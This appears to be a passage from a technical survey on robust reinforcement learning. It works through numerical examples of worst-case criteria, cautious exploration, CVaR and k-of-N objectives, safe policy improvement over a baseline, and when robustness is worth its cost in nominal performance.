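In the two-option example, an agent that refuses to explore can fall back on a known payoff. But if the agent must eventually make an uncertain choice, learning can protect it, so caution may lengthen the search. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) analyses a problem of this kind.

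For example, a company can pay to look for proof that a drug works before deciding whether to launch it. If the drug works, proof arrives at a random time. If it doesn't, proof never arrives, so each month without proof makes the drug look less promising. An ordinary company drops the drug once the chance that it works has fallen to

$$\frac{\text{cost of searching per month}}{\text{rate at which proof arrives} \times \text{gain from launching a working drug instead of dropping it}}.$$

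Suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a month of searching costs 0.1, and proof that a working drug works arrives at an average rate of once a month. The threshold is then 0.1. A company that starts with a belief of 0.5 that the drug works reaches the threshold after 2.2 months without proof.

The robust company has a range of starting beliefs, updates each of them, and plans for the worst one at each moment. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the best plan at the start is to drop the drug after 2.1 months, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.790. But at that point the worst case is dropping a drug that works, so the company keeps searching until even its most optimistic belief has fallen to 0.1, after 2.6 months. This longer search guarantees only 0.777 when evaluated at the start.

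The start-up that waited longer than it had planned made the same kind of reversal. If the range of beliefs is wide enough, a company that foresees the reversal will sometimes stop early, at random, to avoid a long, fruitless search. It randomizes because if it were certain to continue, the worst case would be a drug that doesn't work, and if it were certain to stop, the worst case would be a drug that does. The following figures come from applying Auster and colleagues' formulas to the example.

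| Starting chance that the drug works | First possible stop without proof | Last possible stop | Average search if the drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 months | 2.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | At once | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 0 to 1 | At once | None | 3.2 months |

If the company's beliefs range from 0.2 to 0.8, it has about a 30% chance of dropping the drug in the first month and a half if no proof arrives. If it gets past that point, it searches for 3.6 months. If its beliefs range from 0 to 1, the lack of proof never changes that range, so it stops at random at a constant rate. A company that doesn't foresee its own reversals searches too long and never stops early.

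These results hold only if each choice is better in a different case, as launching and dropping are here. Auster and colleagues point out that if one case were worse whatever the agent chose, the agent would act like an ordinary agent with the most pessimistic belief in the range.

Rectangular sets remove the reversals but not the longer searches. In Epstein and Ji's model, the agent samples more as uncertainty grows, up to a cutoff beyond which it does not sample at all. A longer search by a robust agent than by an ordinary one is therefore not a sign that its training went wrong.

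### Exploring to find a robust policy

During training, the learner doesn't have to follow the policy it will eventually use. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use two policies. The first, which collects the data, assumes the best model in the uncertainty set. The second, which the designer deploys, assumes the worst. In the two-option example, the first policy would act on the highest plausible $q$ and try the unknown option, which would soon produce enough data to identify the better option under either assumption.

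Their method keeps an interval for each transition probability and narrows it as data arrive. With their standard settings, the lower end is roughly the estimate the designer would get by adding 10 imaginary failures to the data, and the upper end is roughly the estimate from adding 10 imaginary successes. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.90, and after 80 in 100, from 0.73 to 0.82. If new results fall outside the current interval, the method gives the old data less weight, and the interval can widen again. The designer can stop at any time and compute a robust policy from the latest intervals.

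This approach requires free access to samples from the true environment, and the designer must know in advance which transitions are possible. It gives no protection while the agent collects data, because the optimistic policy may take serious risks.

Suilen and colleagues tested the method on six problems, including a 99-option bandit and a chain of 30 states in which a failed move sends the agent back to the start. Their method was the first to find an optimal policy in every problem. On the chain, bad early estimates led it to choose wrong actions, but it recovered within about 100 runs. A version of UCRL2, an established optimistic algorithm, needed more than 100,000. All the interval methods explored optimistically, so these results don't show how much worse exploring with the robust policy would have been.

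Optimism becomes harder to apply when some of the uncertainty will remain after training. A car's designer may not yet know how well its brakes work, which tests can reveal, but the road will sometimes be wet however many tests they run. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's, such as a choice of road surface. From the data so far, the learner calculates an optimistic return $J^{o}$ and a pessimistic return $J^{p}$ for each pair of policies. It then chooses

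$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\bar\pi} J^{o}(\pi,\bar\pi), \qquad \bar\pi_t = \arg\min_{\bar\pi} J^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi).$$

The car's learner would therefore choose the policy that brakes best on the worst road, assuming the brakes are as good as the data allow. It would then find the road on which that policy might do worst, test the policy there and update its model. At the end, it would keep the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate of return among those it tried.

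The method needs a model whose error bounds contain the truth with high probability, since otherwise the learner may explore in the wrong places. It also needs a training environment where the adversary can act, such as a test track with changeable surfaces.

On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, robust methods that did not deliberately explore never learned to do it. An ordinary optimistic learner did, but its performance fell sharply as the disturbances grew. A method combining robustness with optimistic exploration also learned the swing and lost less performance under disturbance. A low nominal score is therefore not necessarily caused by robustness itself, since the failed learners may have missed a better policy under the same worst-case objective.

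### When training never reaches the dangerous states

Even by exploring deliberately, an agent can't learn what to do in a state that it can't reach in the training environment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, using an example with two states and two actions. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the nominal model, it starts in the good state and always stays there. One action is better for getting back from the bad state, but the learner doesn't know which.

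The uncertainty set is a total variation ball, so the adversary can move the agent to the bad state with a probability equal to the radius. Suppose the radius is 0.1, a run has three steps, and from the bad state the right action succeeds with nominal probability 0.9 and the wrong one with 0.2. Choosing the wrong action lowers the worst-case return by $0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.2) = 0.07$. A learner that never sees the bad state can only guess, even after a million training runs, so its worst-case return is 0.035 lower on average. It earns the full reward in every training run, so the problem doesn't show in its training scores.

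A simulator that can start from any state solves this easily, because the designer can begin some runs in the bad state and try both actions. Many of the sample counts for robust learning, including those given earlier, assume this kind of access. A simulator that always begins at the normal start may give the learner no useful data about the bad state, however many times the designer runs it.

Lu and colleagues show that learning is possible without such access if there is a state in which the best worst-case return is zero, such as a robot damaged beyond repair. The adversary then uses its whole budget to send the agent there. No decision in that state matters, so the learner doesn't need data about it. In the two-state example, the agent can recover from the bad state, so that state is worth more than zero and the missing data matter.

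Their learner calculates a worst-case value for each action and adds a bonus when it has little data, which encourages it to try the action. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

$$\min\{H, 1/\delta\} \times \frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the radius. As in the earlier sample counts for total variation sets, a larger radius can reduce the number, but here only when the condition about the zero-value state holds.

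States that are possible but rare cause a milder version of the problem. If the nominal model reaches the bad state in one run out of 1,000, the learner needs about 1,000 runs for each visit. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures the difficulty with a "supremal visitation ratio", roughly how many times more often the worst-case model visits a state than the nominal one does. The paper proves that efficient learning requires this ratio to be moderate, and gives algorithms whose losses grow with it no faster than necessary.

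*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) gives a method for problems too large for a table, with guarantees that don't worsen with the number of states. Like a Kullback-Leibler ball, the method still assumes that transitions impossible in the nominal model are also impossible in the worst-case model. A designer who is worried about such transitions has to build them into the training environment.

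### Exploring when mistakes are real

A bonus for rarely tried actions is largest at the start, when the agent has the least data. The agent may therefore take its greatest risks early, even if the policy it eventually learns is robust. This is acceptable in a simulator but not in deployment.

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) reverse the order in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible models and values each action at a chosen quantile of the results. For example, suppose an option's probability of success is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Its 5% quantile is 0.05 and its 90% quantile is 0.9, so an agent with a sure alternative worth 0.5 avoids the option at the low quantile and tries it at the high one.

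The agent starts with a low quantile and raises it over time, especially for actions it has rarely tried. The schedule has to depend on time as well as on the number of trials, because if the quantile rose only with trials of the same action, the agent might never start exploring. The effect of the choice of quantile shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

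Song and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, whether they compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment or with the best robust one. The average shortfall per step therefore approaches zero. But this is a long-run guarantee, and an agent that discounts the future gains less from exploring later. In the two-option example with $q = 0.3$, exploring at once adds 1.15 to the expected return, while exploring after 10 steps adds only 0.40. Early caution is worthwhile when a failed trial could do serious damage, but here a failed trial would lose only 0.5.

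The designer can also apply pessimism only to safety. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite number of plausible models and let the agent act only in ways that satisfy the safety constraints in all of them. Within those limits, the agent can explore what is uncertain, including options that might yield no reward. The method kept agents safe in simulations and on real robots. Its theoretical guarantees hold with high probability under regularity conditions, and the constraints have to cover whatever the designer wants to avoid.

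If the designer can't list the dangers, the agent can leave the risky trials to someone else. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps its most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 90%, and then plans for the worst of these.

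At each step, the agent randomly draws a model of the environment and a guess at the mentor's policy from its beliefs. It asks the mentor to act if that policy would earn more in that model than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. In the two-option example, with returns scaled so that earning 1 forever counts as 1, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. If it thinks the unknown option is good with probability 0.3, expects the mentor to try it, and draws the random amount uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks in about 7.5% of steps. This is the chance of drawing both the good model and a random amount below 0.5. Once the mentor has tried the option, the agent knows whether it is good.

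Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking falls to zero. If the share is high enough, there is also a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes that the agent will never be the first to cause any given kind of event from a broad class. This holds even if nobody identified the event as dangerous beforehand, although the mentor may still cause it.

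These guarantees hold only if the agent's models include the true environment and the policies it considers include the mentor's. The exact method also needs too much computation to run in general. And the agent may learn only from what the mentor tries. If the mentor always takes the option known to pay 0.5, the agent can satisfy the performance guarantee without discovering whether the other option pays 1.

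## Softer criteria for an agent that has become too cautious

When a robust agent abstains too often, the designer should first check the uncertainty set, because shrinking its radius or adding a missing link between its parts may solve the problem. But sometimes every model in the set is plausible and the agent is still too cautious, because the worst-case criterion scores each policy only on its worst model. The designer can then keep the set and change how the agent scores policies over it. One option is a weighted sum of nominal and worst-case performance, although this uses only two models for each policy.

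### Averaging over the worst models

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse at three speeds. The designer has five models of the floor and considers them equally likely.

| Speed | Very dry | Dry | Nominal | Wet | Icy | Average of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ordinary learner drives fast, which gives a nominal return of 10, while the robust learner drives slowly because that gives the highest worst-case return, 4. A learner that maximises the average return over the two worst models drives at medium speed. Compared with driving slowly, this raises the nominal return by 4 and lowers the worst-case return by 1. If the other four floors stay equally likely, driving slowly has a higher expected return than driving at medium speed only when the chance of ice is above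 80%.

This criterion is conditional value at risk again, but here it averages over the worst models instead of the worst random outcomes within one known model. For a share $\alpha$ of the probability, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \max_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\;\eta - J(\pi,M)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the cut-off between the worst share of models and the rest. For the medium speed and a share of 40%, the cut-off is 7. Only the icy floor falls below it, by 4, so the average shortfall over the five models is 0.8. Dividing this by the share, 0.4, gives 2, and $7 - 2 = 5$, which matches the table.

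This calculation still has an adversary, but a weaker one. It can give each model at most $1/\alpha$ times its original probability. When the share $\alpha$ is 40%, no model can receive more than half the total probability, so the adversary has to spread it over at least two floors. When $\alpha$ is 20% or less, it can put all the probability on the icy floor, and the criterion becomes the plain worst case. When $\alpha$ is 100%, it can't change the probabilities, and the criterion is the average over all five models.

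In this example, medium speed is best for any share from about 27% to 87%, so the exact share hardly matters. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic and optimise the average over the whole set. Here, optimising the average would mean driving fast, which gives no protection.

In problems with many steps, it also matters when the averaging happens. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) distinguish a static criterion, which they apply once to the return of the whole run, from earlier criteria that build robustness into every step of the Bellman equation. Step-by-step criteria are easier to compute but can be much more cautious than the share of outcomes they count at each step suggests. If two independent steps each count only their worst 40% of outcomes, the result averages over cases where both go badly, which happen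 only 16% of the time.

### Drawing N models and training on the worst k

The worst models change with the policy, so a learner has to keep finding them as it improves. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) proposes doing this by sampling. The learner draws $N$ models at random, finds the $k$ on which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy's average performance on those $k$. This is ordinary averaging when $k = N$ and close to the plain worst case when $k = 1$ and $N$ is large. As $N$ grows with $k/N$ fixed, the criterion approaches conditional value at risk over the worst $k/N$ share of models.

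The cut-off is gradual when the warehouse robot draws only a few floors. If it draws two and trains on the worse one, the five floors get weights of 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%, from worst to best. Medium speed then scores 5.96, fast 5.00 and slow 4, so the robot again drives at medium speed.

The learner still needs models to draw from. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) made them by training 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same experience. Each network started from different random values and saw the examples in a different order. Such networks agree about familiar situations but tend to disagree about new ones. The transition probabilities were known, so only the rewards were uncertain.

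Training the policy on image tasks took 100 rounds. In each round, the learner averaged the $k$ worst of $N$ newly drawn reward functions and calculated how much more each action would have earned than the current policy. It added these differences, called regrets, to running totals, then took actions in proportion to the positive totals. For example, if guessing earns an average of 0.05 under those $k$ functions and asking for help earns 0.25, an agent that does each half the time earns 0.15. The regret is 0.10 for asking and −0.10 for guessing, so the agent moves towards asking.

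### What the cautious agents learned

In each task, the agents trained with rewards in a familiar setting, and the experimenters then observed them in an unfamiliar one, where they got no rewards and couldn't learn further. The ordinary agents each relied on a single network. The most cautious agent used 1-of-20, which means it trained on the worst of 20 networks.

In the first task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten are labels, which earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which the experimenters call asking for help, always earns 0.25, but nothing marks it as safe. After training on 60,000 digits, the agents saw pictures of clothing and letters.

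The ordinary agents asked for help with about 2% of the clothing images and 1% of the letters. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters when it learned one policy for a whole collection of images, and with 89% and 68% when it learned a separate policy for each image. Learning separate policies lets the adversary choose the worst networks for each image separately, much as a rectangular set lets it choose separately for each state. When the cautious agent did not ask for help with a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as "o" or "s".

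In the 2021 version of their paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest why the agent could find the safe action by itself. Asking for help always has the same reward, so training pushes every network towards predicting that reward for any image. The networks' predictions differ for the labels but not for help, so judging actions by the worst prediction makes only the labels look bad.

The second task has no single safe action. Choosing label $a$ earns $a+1$ if it is correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if it is wrong. Choosing label 9 can earn 10 or lose 1.22, while choosing label 0 can earn 1 or lose 0.22. If all digits are equally likely, a blind guess has the same expected reward, −0.1, whichever label is chosen. When shown clothing, the cautious agents chose lower labels on average than the others, which limits the loss from a wrong guess. The differences were smaller for letters when the agents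 learned one policy for the whole collection.

The third task adds a help action to the second, with a reward of 0.05 when a signal shows that help is available and −1.22 when it isn't. When help was available, the cautious agents asked for it with unfamiliar images much more often than the others did. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low labels instead. A rule such as "ask for help whenever the image looks strange" would have failed.

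The experimenters then repeated the first task with noisy rewards and less training data. With 10% of the digits, caution had an even stronger effect on unfamiliar images than with the full set. With 1%, training on fewer of the worst networks no longer made the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that the help reward was constant.

More robust agents perform worse on the familiar digits. The following figures are for agents that learned a separate policy for each image. The 10-of-10 agent averages all the networks it draws, so it isn't cautious.

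| Task | Correct, 10-of-10 | Correct, 1-of-20 | Asks for help, 1-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help always available | 99.4% | 96.9% | 2.8% |
| Help sometimes available, and available now | 99.3% | 84.1% | 10.4% |
| Noisy rewards, 1% of the data | 96.1% | 87.0% | 5.8% |
| Noisy rewards, 10% of the data | 98.7% | 88.8% | 9.1% |
| Noisy rewards, all the data | 99.4% | 96.6% | 2.5% |

The cautious agent loses about 0.018 in reward per digit in the first row and 15 percentage points of accuracy in the second. The 1% row is the worst trade-off, since the agent loses nine points on familiar digits and its extra caution doesn't help with unfamiliar images.

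The agent's gain is harder to measure because the unfamiliar images have no official rewards. If every digit label counts as wrong for clothing, the 1-of-20 agent in the first task earns about 0.22 per image, while the ordinary agents earn less than 0.01.

In the last task, which requires planning, a car drives along a two-lane road and earns a reward of 1 for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 for each space off the road, and twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. It can see two spaces ahead but can drive at speed 3, so it may hit something it could not have seen. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When the experimenters put them on the road, the non-robust agents almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds.

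The cautious drivers had never experienced a collision on the road, but some of their networks generalized the penalty from the roadside to the road. Without any experience of collisions, the networks probably would not have predicted a penalty. An ensemble can protect an agent only from dangers that at least some of its networks predict.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that, when only the rewards are uncertain, the method approaches the best policy for its criterion as the number of rounds grows. The bound is loose, allowing an error of about 1.6 after 100 rounds at 95% confidence on the first task, where no reward exceeds 1. The scores levelled off early in training, which is better evidence of convergence. The current method also stores its policy as a table and evaluates it exactly under every network it draws, which would be too slow for large problems.

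### When the agent can't always see its rewards

In the tasks above, rewards disappear only after training. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) studies agents that also miss some of their rewards during training. In its example, a robot waters house plants and gets feedback only when someone is watching. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

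When the robot saw its rewards in only one half of a room, a neural network that predicted the missing rewards let it water properly in both halves. Without these predictions, it could not have known whether the plants in the other half needed water. But predicting rewards also led to a mistake when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unobserved half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

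A test of the k-of-N method used a larger garden, where the robot could see the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti in one half. The other half also contained unfamiliar plants. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type about 4.0 times per run, more often than it watered familiar plants in the observed half. With 500 networks, the 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 robots both watered that type about 0.8 times per run. They also watered familiar plants more than the ordinary robot did, about 30% more in the observed half and 16% more in the other.

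The increase for familiar plants makes this result harder to interpret. Caution alone should not make a robot water more, so part of the difference may come from using many networks instead of one. A 10-of-10 robot would have separated the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one. The ordinary robot's average for the unfamiliar type is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0. If the unfamiliar plants did need water, the cautious robots would have let them dry out.

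### Comparing with the policy already in use

A company or hospital often has a working policy, the baseline, and wants to know whether a new one is safe to adopt. A common robust test accepts the new policy only if its worst possible return is higher than the baseline's best possible return. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows how this test can go wrong.

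In their example, the baseline makes a poor choice in a state the designer understands well. It then reaches a second state with an unknown transition, where it already takes the best action. The optimal policy corrects the first choice and keeps the baseline's action in the second state.

| Policy | Return if the unknown is good | Return if the unknown is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
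| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The test rejects the optimal policy because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10. But these returns come from different models, and the unknown transition can't be bad for one policy and good for the other. In either model, the optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline. The test would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, since its worst return, −10, is below its best, 10.

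Petrik and colleagues instead compare the policies within each model and maximise the smallest improvement over the baseline $\pi_B$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal U} \bigl[\,J(\pi,M) - J(\pi_B,M)\,\bigr].$$

Keeping the baseline policy gives a score of exactly 0, so the best score is never negative. As long as the true model is in the set, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline.

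In exchange, the agent is no longer protected against losses that the baseline also suffers. Suppose the agent in the example could also abstain for a sure return of 0. It would abstain under the plain worst-case criterion, because 0 is better than −9, but not under the regret criterion, because abstaining earns 10 less than the baseline if the unknown is good. An agent trained with the regret criterion can therefore have the same worst outcomes as a reckless baseline.

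The criterion is also harder to optimise. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in one model and 1 in the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each alternative improves on the baseline in only one model, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss averages 2.5 and 1.5, which is 0.5 better than the baseline in both models. A learner that always takes the same action in a given state would miss this improvement. Petrik and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets.

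Their practical method assumes that the transitions for the baseline's own actions are known exactly. This is often nearly true, because most of the data usually come from running the baseline. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, and this leaves an ordinary robust problem that a computer can solve quickly. But if the assumption is wrong, the true model may lie outside the reduced set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

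In a simulated website problem, this method reliably improved on the baseline, and its advantage over the other methods was largest when data were scarce. Solving the nominal model sometimes gave a policy much worse than the baseline. In a second problem, buying and selling electricity with a battery, the method did best in most cases. It could keep the baseline where the data were poor and change it elsewhere, while the common test must accept or reject a new policy as a whole.

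### Choosing between equally robust policies

Both of these approaches can lower the worst case. Abate and colleagues developed a criterion that cannot, because it only chooses among policies that have the best possible worst case. From these it selects a best-effort policy, which is one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every model of the set and better in at least one.

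Ties often happen when no policy can earn any reward in the worst model. In Abate and colleagues' example, an agent tries to leave a state with no reward for one that gives 1 per step. Action 1 succeeds with probability $\xi$ and action 2 with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and both actions always fail, so every policy has a return of 0. A robust learner therefore ranks the two actions equally, although action 2 is better for every other value of $\xi$. At $\xi = 0.25$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 2.90 for always taking action 1 and 4.50 for always taking action 2.

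The algorithm first solves the usual robust problem. If several policies tie, it solves the problem again with only the tied actions, this time for the best model in the set. If some still tie, it compares how quickly each policy's return improves as the model moves away from the worst case, and how slowly the return falls as the model moves away from the best.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a slippery grid where the agent can make each move in two ways. One has a known chance of slipping, and the other's chance is no higher and may be lower. Both have the same worst case, so PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, mostly took whichever action came first in the file. It used the potentially better action in about 22% of states when that action came last and in 85–90% when it came first. With the tie-break, it used that action in every state in every test. On a grid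 with 10,000 states, the tie-break increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds.

The method helps only with exact ties. The warehouse robot's worst case is 4 at slow speed and 3 at medium speed, so the robot still drives slowly. If the medium speed also returned 4 on ice, it would dominate the slow speed and the robot would switch. If it returned 3.99, the robot would keep driving slowly, even though the worst-case difference would be negligible. Abate and colleagues name near-ties as a topic for future work.

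Several best-effort policies can also remain, with none dominating the others. Choosing the one with the highest best case may favour a policy that does well only in an unlikely model. A designer who trusts the nominal model can instead choose the one with the best nominal performance, as Xu and Mannor do.

### Reasons to keep the plain worst case

The plain worst case doesn't require probabilities for the models, which can be hard to justify. Suppose the warehouse designer adds ten more models that are nearly identical to the very dry floor and again treats all models as equally likely. The worst 40% is now six models out of 15. Driving fast scores 8.17 and driving at medium speed scores 7.33, so the robot drives fast, although nobody has learned anything new about ice. The plain worst case is still 4 for the slow speed and 3 for the medium one. With an ensemble of networks, the probabilities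 come from the network design and the training method, perhaps without anyone choosing them deliberately.

A designer can also build the set from data without starting from a prior. Petrik and colleagues use a bound that holds whatever the true transition probabilities are. With $n$ samples of every state and action, $S$ states and $A$ actions, they can be 95% confident that the changes in the probabilities for each state and action add up to at most

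$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S A\, 2^{S}}{0.05}}.$$

For 10 states and two actions, this is about 0.51 after 100 samples of each state-action pair, so the adversary can move about a quarter of the probability. After 10,000 samples of each pair, it can move about 2.5%. Such sets can be wide when data are scarce, but justifying them doesn't require beliefs about which models are likely.

The guarantee is also easier to explain and to challenge. A specialist can challenge the claim "The return is at least 4 on every floor we listed" by naming a floor that isn't on the list. "The average over the worst 40% of floors is 5" allows a return of 3 on ice, which may be unacceptable if it means the robot fell and injured someone. For rectangular sets, the plain criterion also keeps its fast step-by-step solution.

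A designer who keeps the plain worst case for these reasons can still add the best-effort tie-break, because it never lowers the guarantee.

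## Judging whether the margin is worth its cost

A robust agent is worth using if its gains in the models where the ordinary agent does poorly make up for its loss in the nominal model. The nominal score a robust agent gives up plus the worst-case score it gains never exceeds the gap between the ordinary policy's nominal and worst-case scores, so the designer can settle some cases before training anything, but others need tests.

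### How much an ordinary policy can lose

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that an ordinary policy's worst-case return can fall short of the best possible by an amount proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the returns of any two policies differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so they conclude that the ordinary policy can be as bad as an arbitrary one, up to a constant factor.

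The example has two states. In the first, the agent can wait and receive no reward, or move to the second, where it earns 1 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, moving gives a reward of $-1$. In the nominal model the agent can stay in the second state forever, so moving is worth $-1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 98$. The uncertainty set contains one other model, where the agent returns to the first state each time it collects the reward. In that model, the ordinary policy alternates between rewards of $-1$ and $1$. Each round trip is worth $-1 + 0.99 = -0.01$ because the second reward is discounted, and the discounted total over all trips is $-0.50$.

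Waiting scores 0 in both models, so the robust policy waits. It gains 0.50 in the worst case but gives up 98 in the nominal model, and few designers would accept that exchange. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it gains about 5 and gives up about 998. The theorem describes how fast the loss can grow with the horizon, but avoiding that loss may still not be worthwhile.

The conclusion reverses with different numbers. Suppose one action leads to a sure reward of 0.9 per step, and another leads to 1 per step in the nominal model and nothing in the alternative. The robust policy takes the first action. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted return is 10 lower than the nominal policy's in the nominal model and 90 higher in the alternative.

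The models in these examples differ completely in at least one transition, but small changes can do similar damage if they accumulate. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which the agent goes right for an immediate reward of 1 or left along a chain of states. The only reward on the left is at the end of the chain, and it is large enough that going left is worth 1.01 after discounting in the nominal model. In a slightly different model, each move along the chain succeeds with probability 0.99 instead of 1, and one failure loses the reward.

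In the altered model, going left is worth $1.01 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.91, after 10 uncertain moves, 0.37 after 100, and less than 0.01 after 500. Going right is worth 1 in both models. Choosing right therefore gives up 0.01 in the nominal model whatever the length of the chain, and in the altered model it gains 0.09 with 10 moves, 0.63 with 100, and 0.99 with 500. With 100 moves, even choosing the direction by coin toss does better in the altered model than always going left. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to the sparse reward, since an agent rewarded at every step would keep most of its reward after a late failure.

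### How likely the bad model has to be

A designer can turn the two quantities into a question about probability. Let $q$ be the chance that the true model is the one in which the ordinary policy does worst, and suppose that the nominal model is true otherwise. In the bad model, the robust policy gains at least the protection, because its return there can't be lower than its own worst case. The robust policy therefore has the higher expected return whenever

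$$q > \frac{\text{price}}{\text{price} + \text{protection}}.$$

The following table applies this rule to the examples above and to some earlier ones.

| Problem | Price | Protection | Chance of the bad model above which robustness pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to enter the second state | 98 | 0.50 | 99.5% |
| Machine repairs, rectangular set, radius 0.09 | 2.19 | 1.16 | 65% |
| Coin game, radius 1, one round | 0.333 | 0.474 | 41% |
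| Machine replacement, uncertain running costs | 1.97 | 3.60 | 35% |
| Chain with 100 uncertain moves | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.6% |

The designer still has to judge whether the bad model is that likely. In the coin game, the bad model is one where the coins tend to repeat their last count, and hardly anyone would give that a 41% chance. Widening the uncertainty set can increase the protection and so lower the required probability, but it also replaces the bad model with a more extreme one. The rule also leaves out every model between the nominal one and the bad one. A policy may do better in the worst model but worse in milder ones that are more likely to occur, so the calculation is only a first check.

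### When ordinary training is enough

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) gives a condition under which robust training can add little. The performance measure is the agent's undiscounted long-run average reward per step, and the uncertainty set is a total variation set of radius $\sigma$.

The condition also depends on how much a bad state matters. Two agents that start in different states may eventually earn the same average, but one of them may collect more along the way. The nominal bias span $H_0$ is the largest such difference between two starting states under optimal play, or 1 if that is larger. It measures how much reward the agent loses by landing in a bad state, and is usually large when recovery takes a long time. Yang and colleagues prove that some nominally optimal policy satisfies

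$$N(\pi) - W(\pi) \le \sigma H_0.$$

At each step, the adversary can move a share $\sigma$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst. Reaching the worst state instead of the best loses at most $H_0$, so the average falls by at most $\sigma H_0$ per step. The nominal performance given up for robustness and the worst-case performance gained add up to no more than this drop, so their sum is also at most $\sigma H_0$ per step.

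For example, a machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing during repairs. It breaks down with probability 0.05 per step, and a repair finishes with probability 0.2 per step. The machine works 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 per step, and its bias span is $1/(0.05 + 0.2) = 4$. With a radius of 0.01, the worst case is a breakdown probability of 0.06 and a repair probability of 0.19, which lowers the average reward to 0.76. The loss is 0.04, which equals $\sigma H_0$.

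A second machine breaks down a tenth as often but takes ten times as long to repair. It also works 80% of the time in the nominal model, but its bias span is 40, and its worst-case average at the same radius is 0.4. If the first machine's worst-case loss of 0.04 per step is too small to matter, its designer can skip robust training. The second machine's designer can't yet rule out robust training, because its worst-case loss is 0.4 per step.

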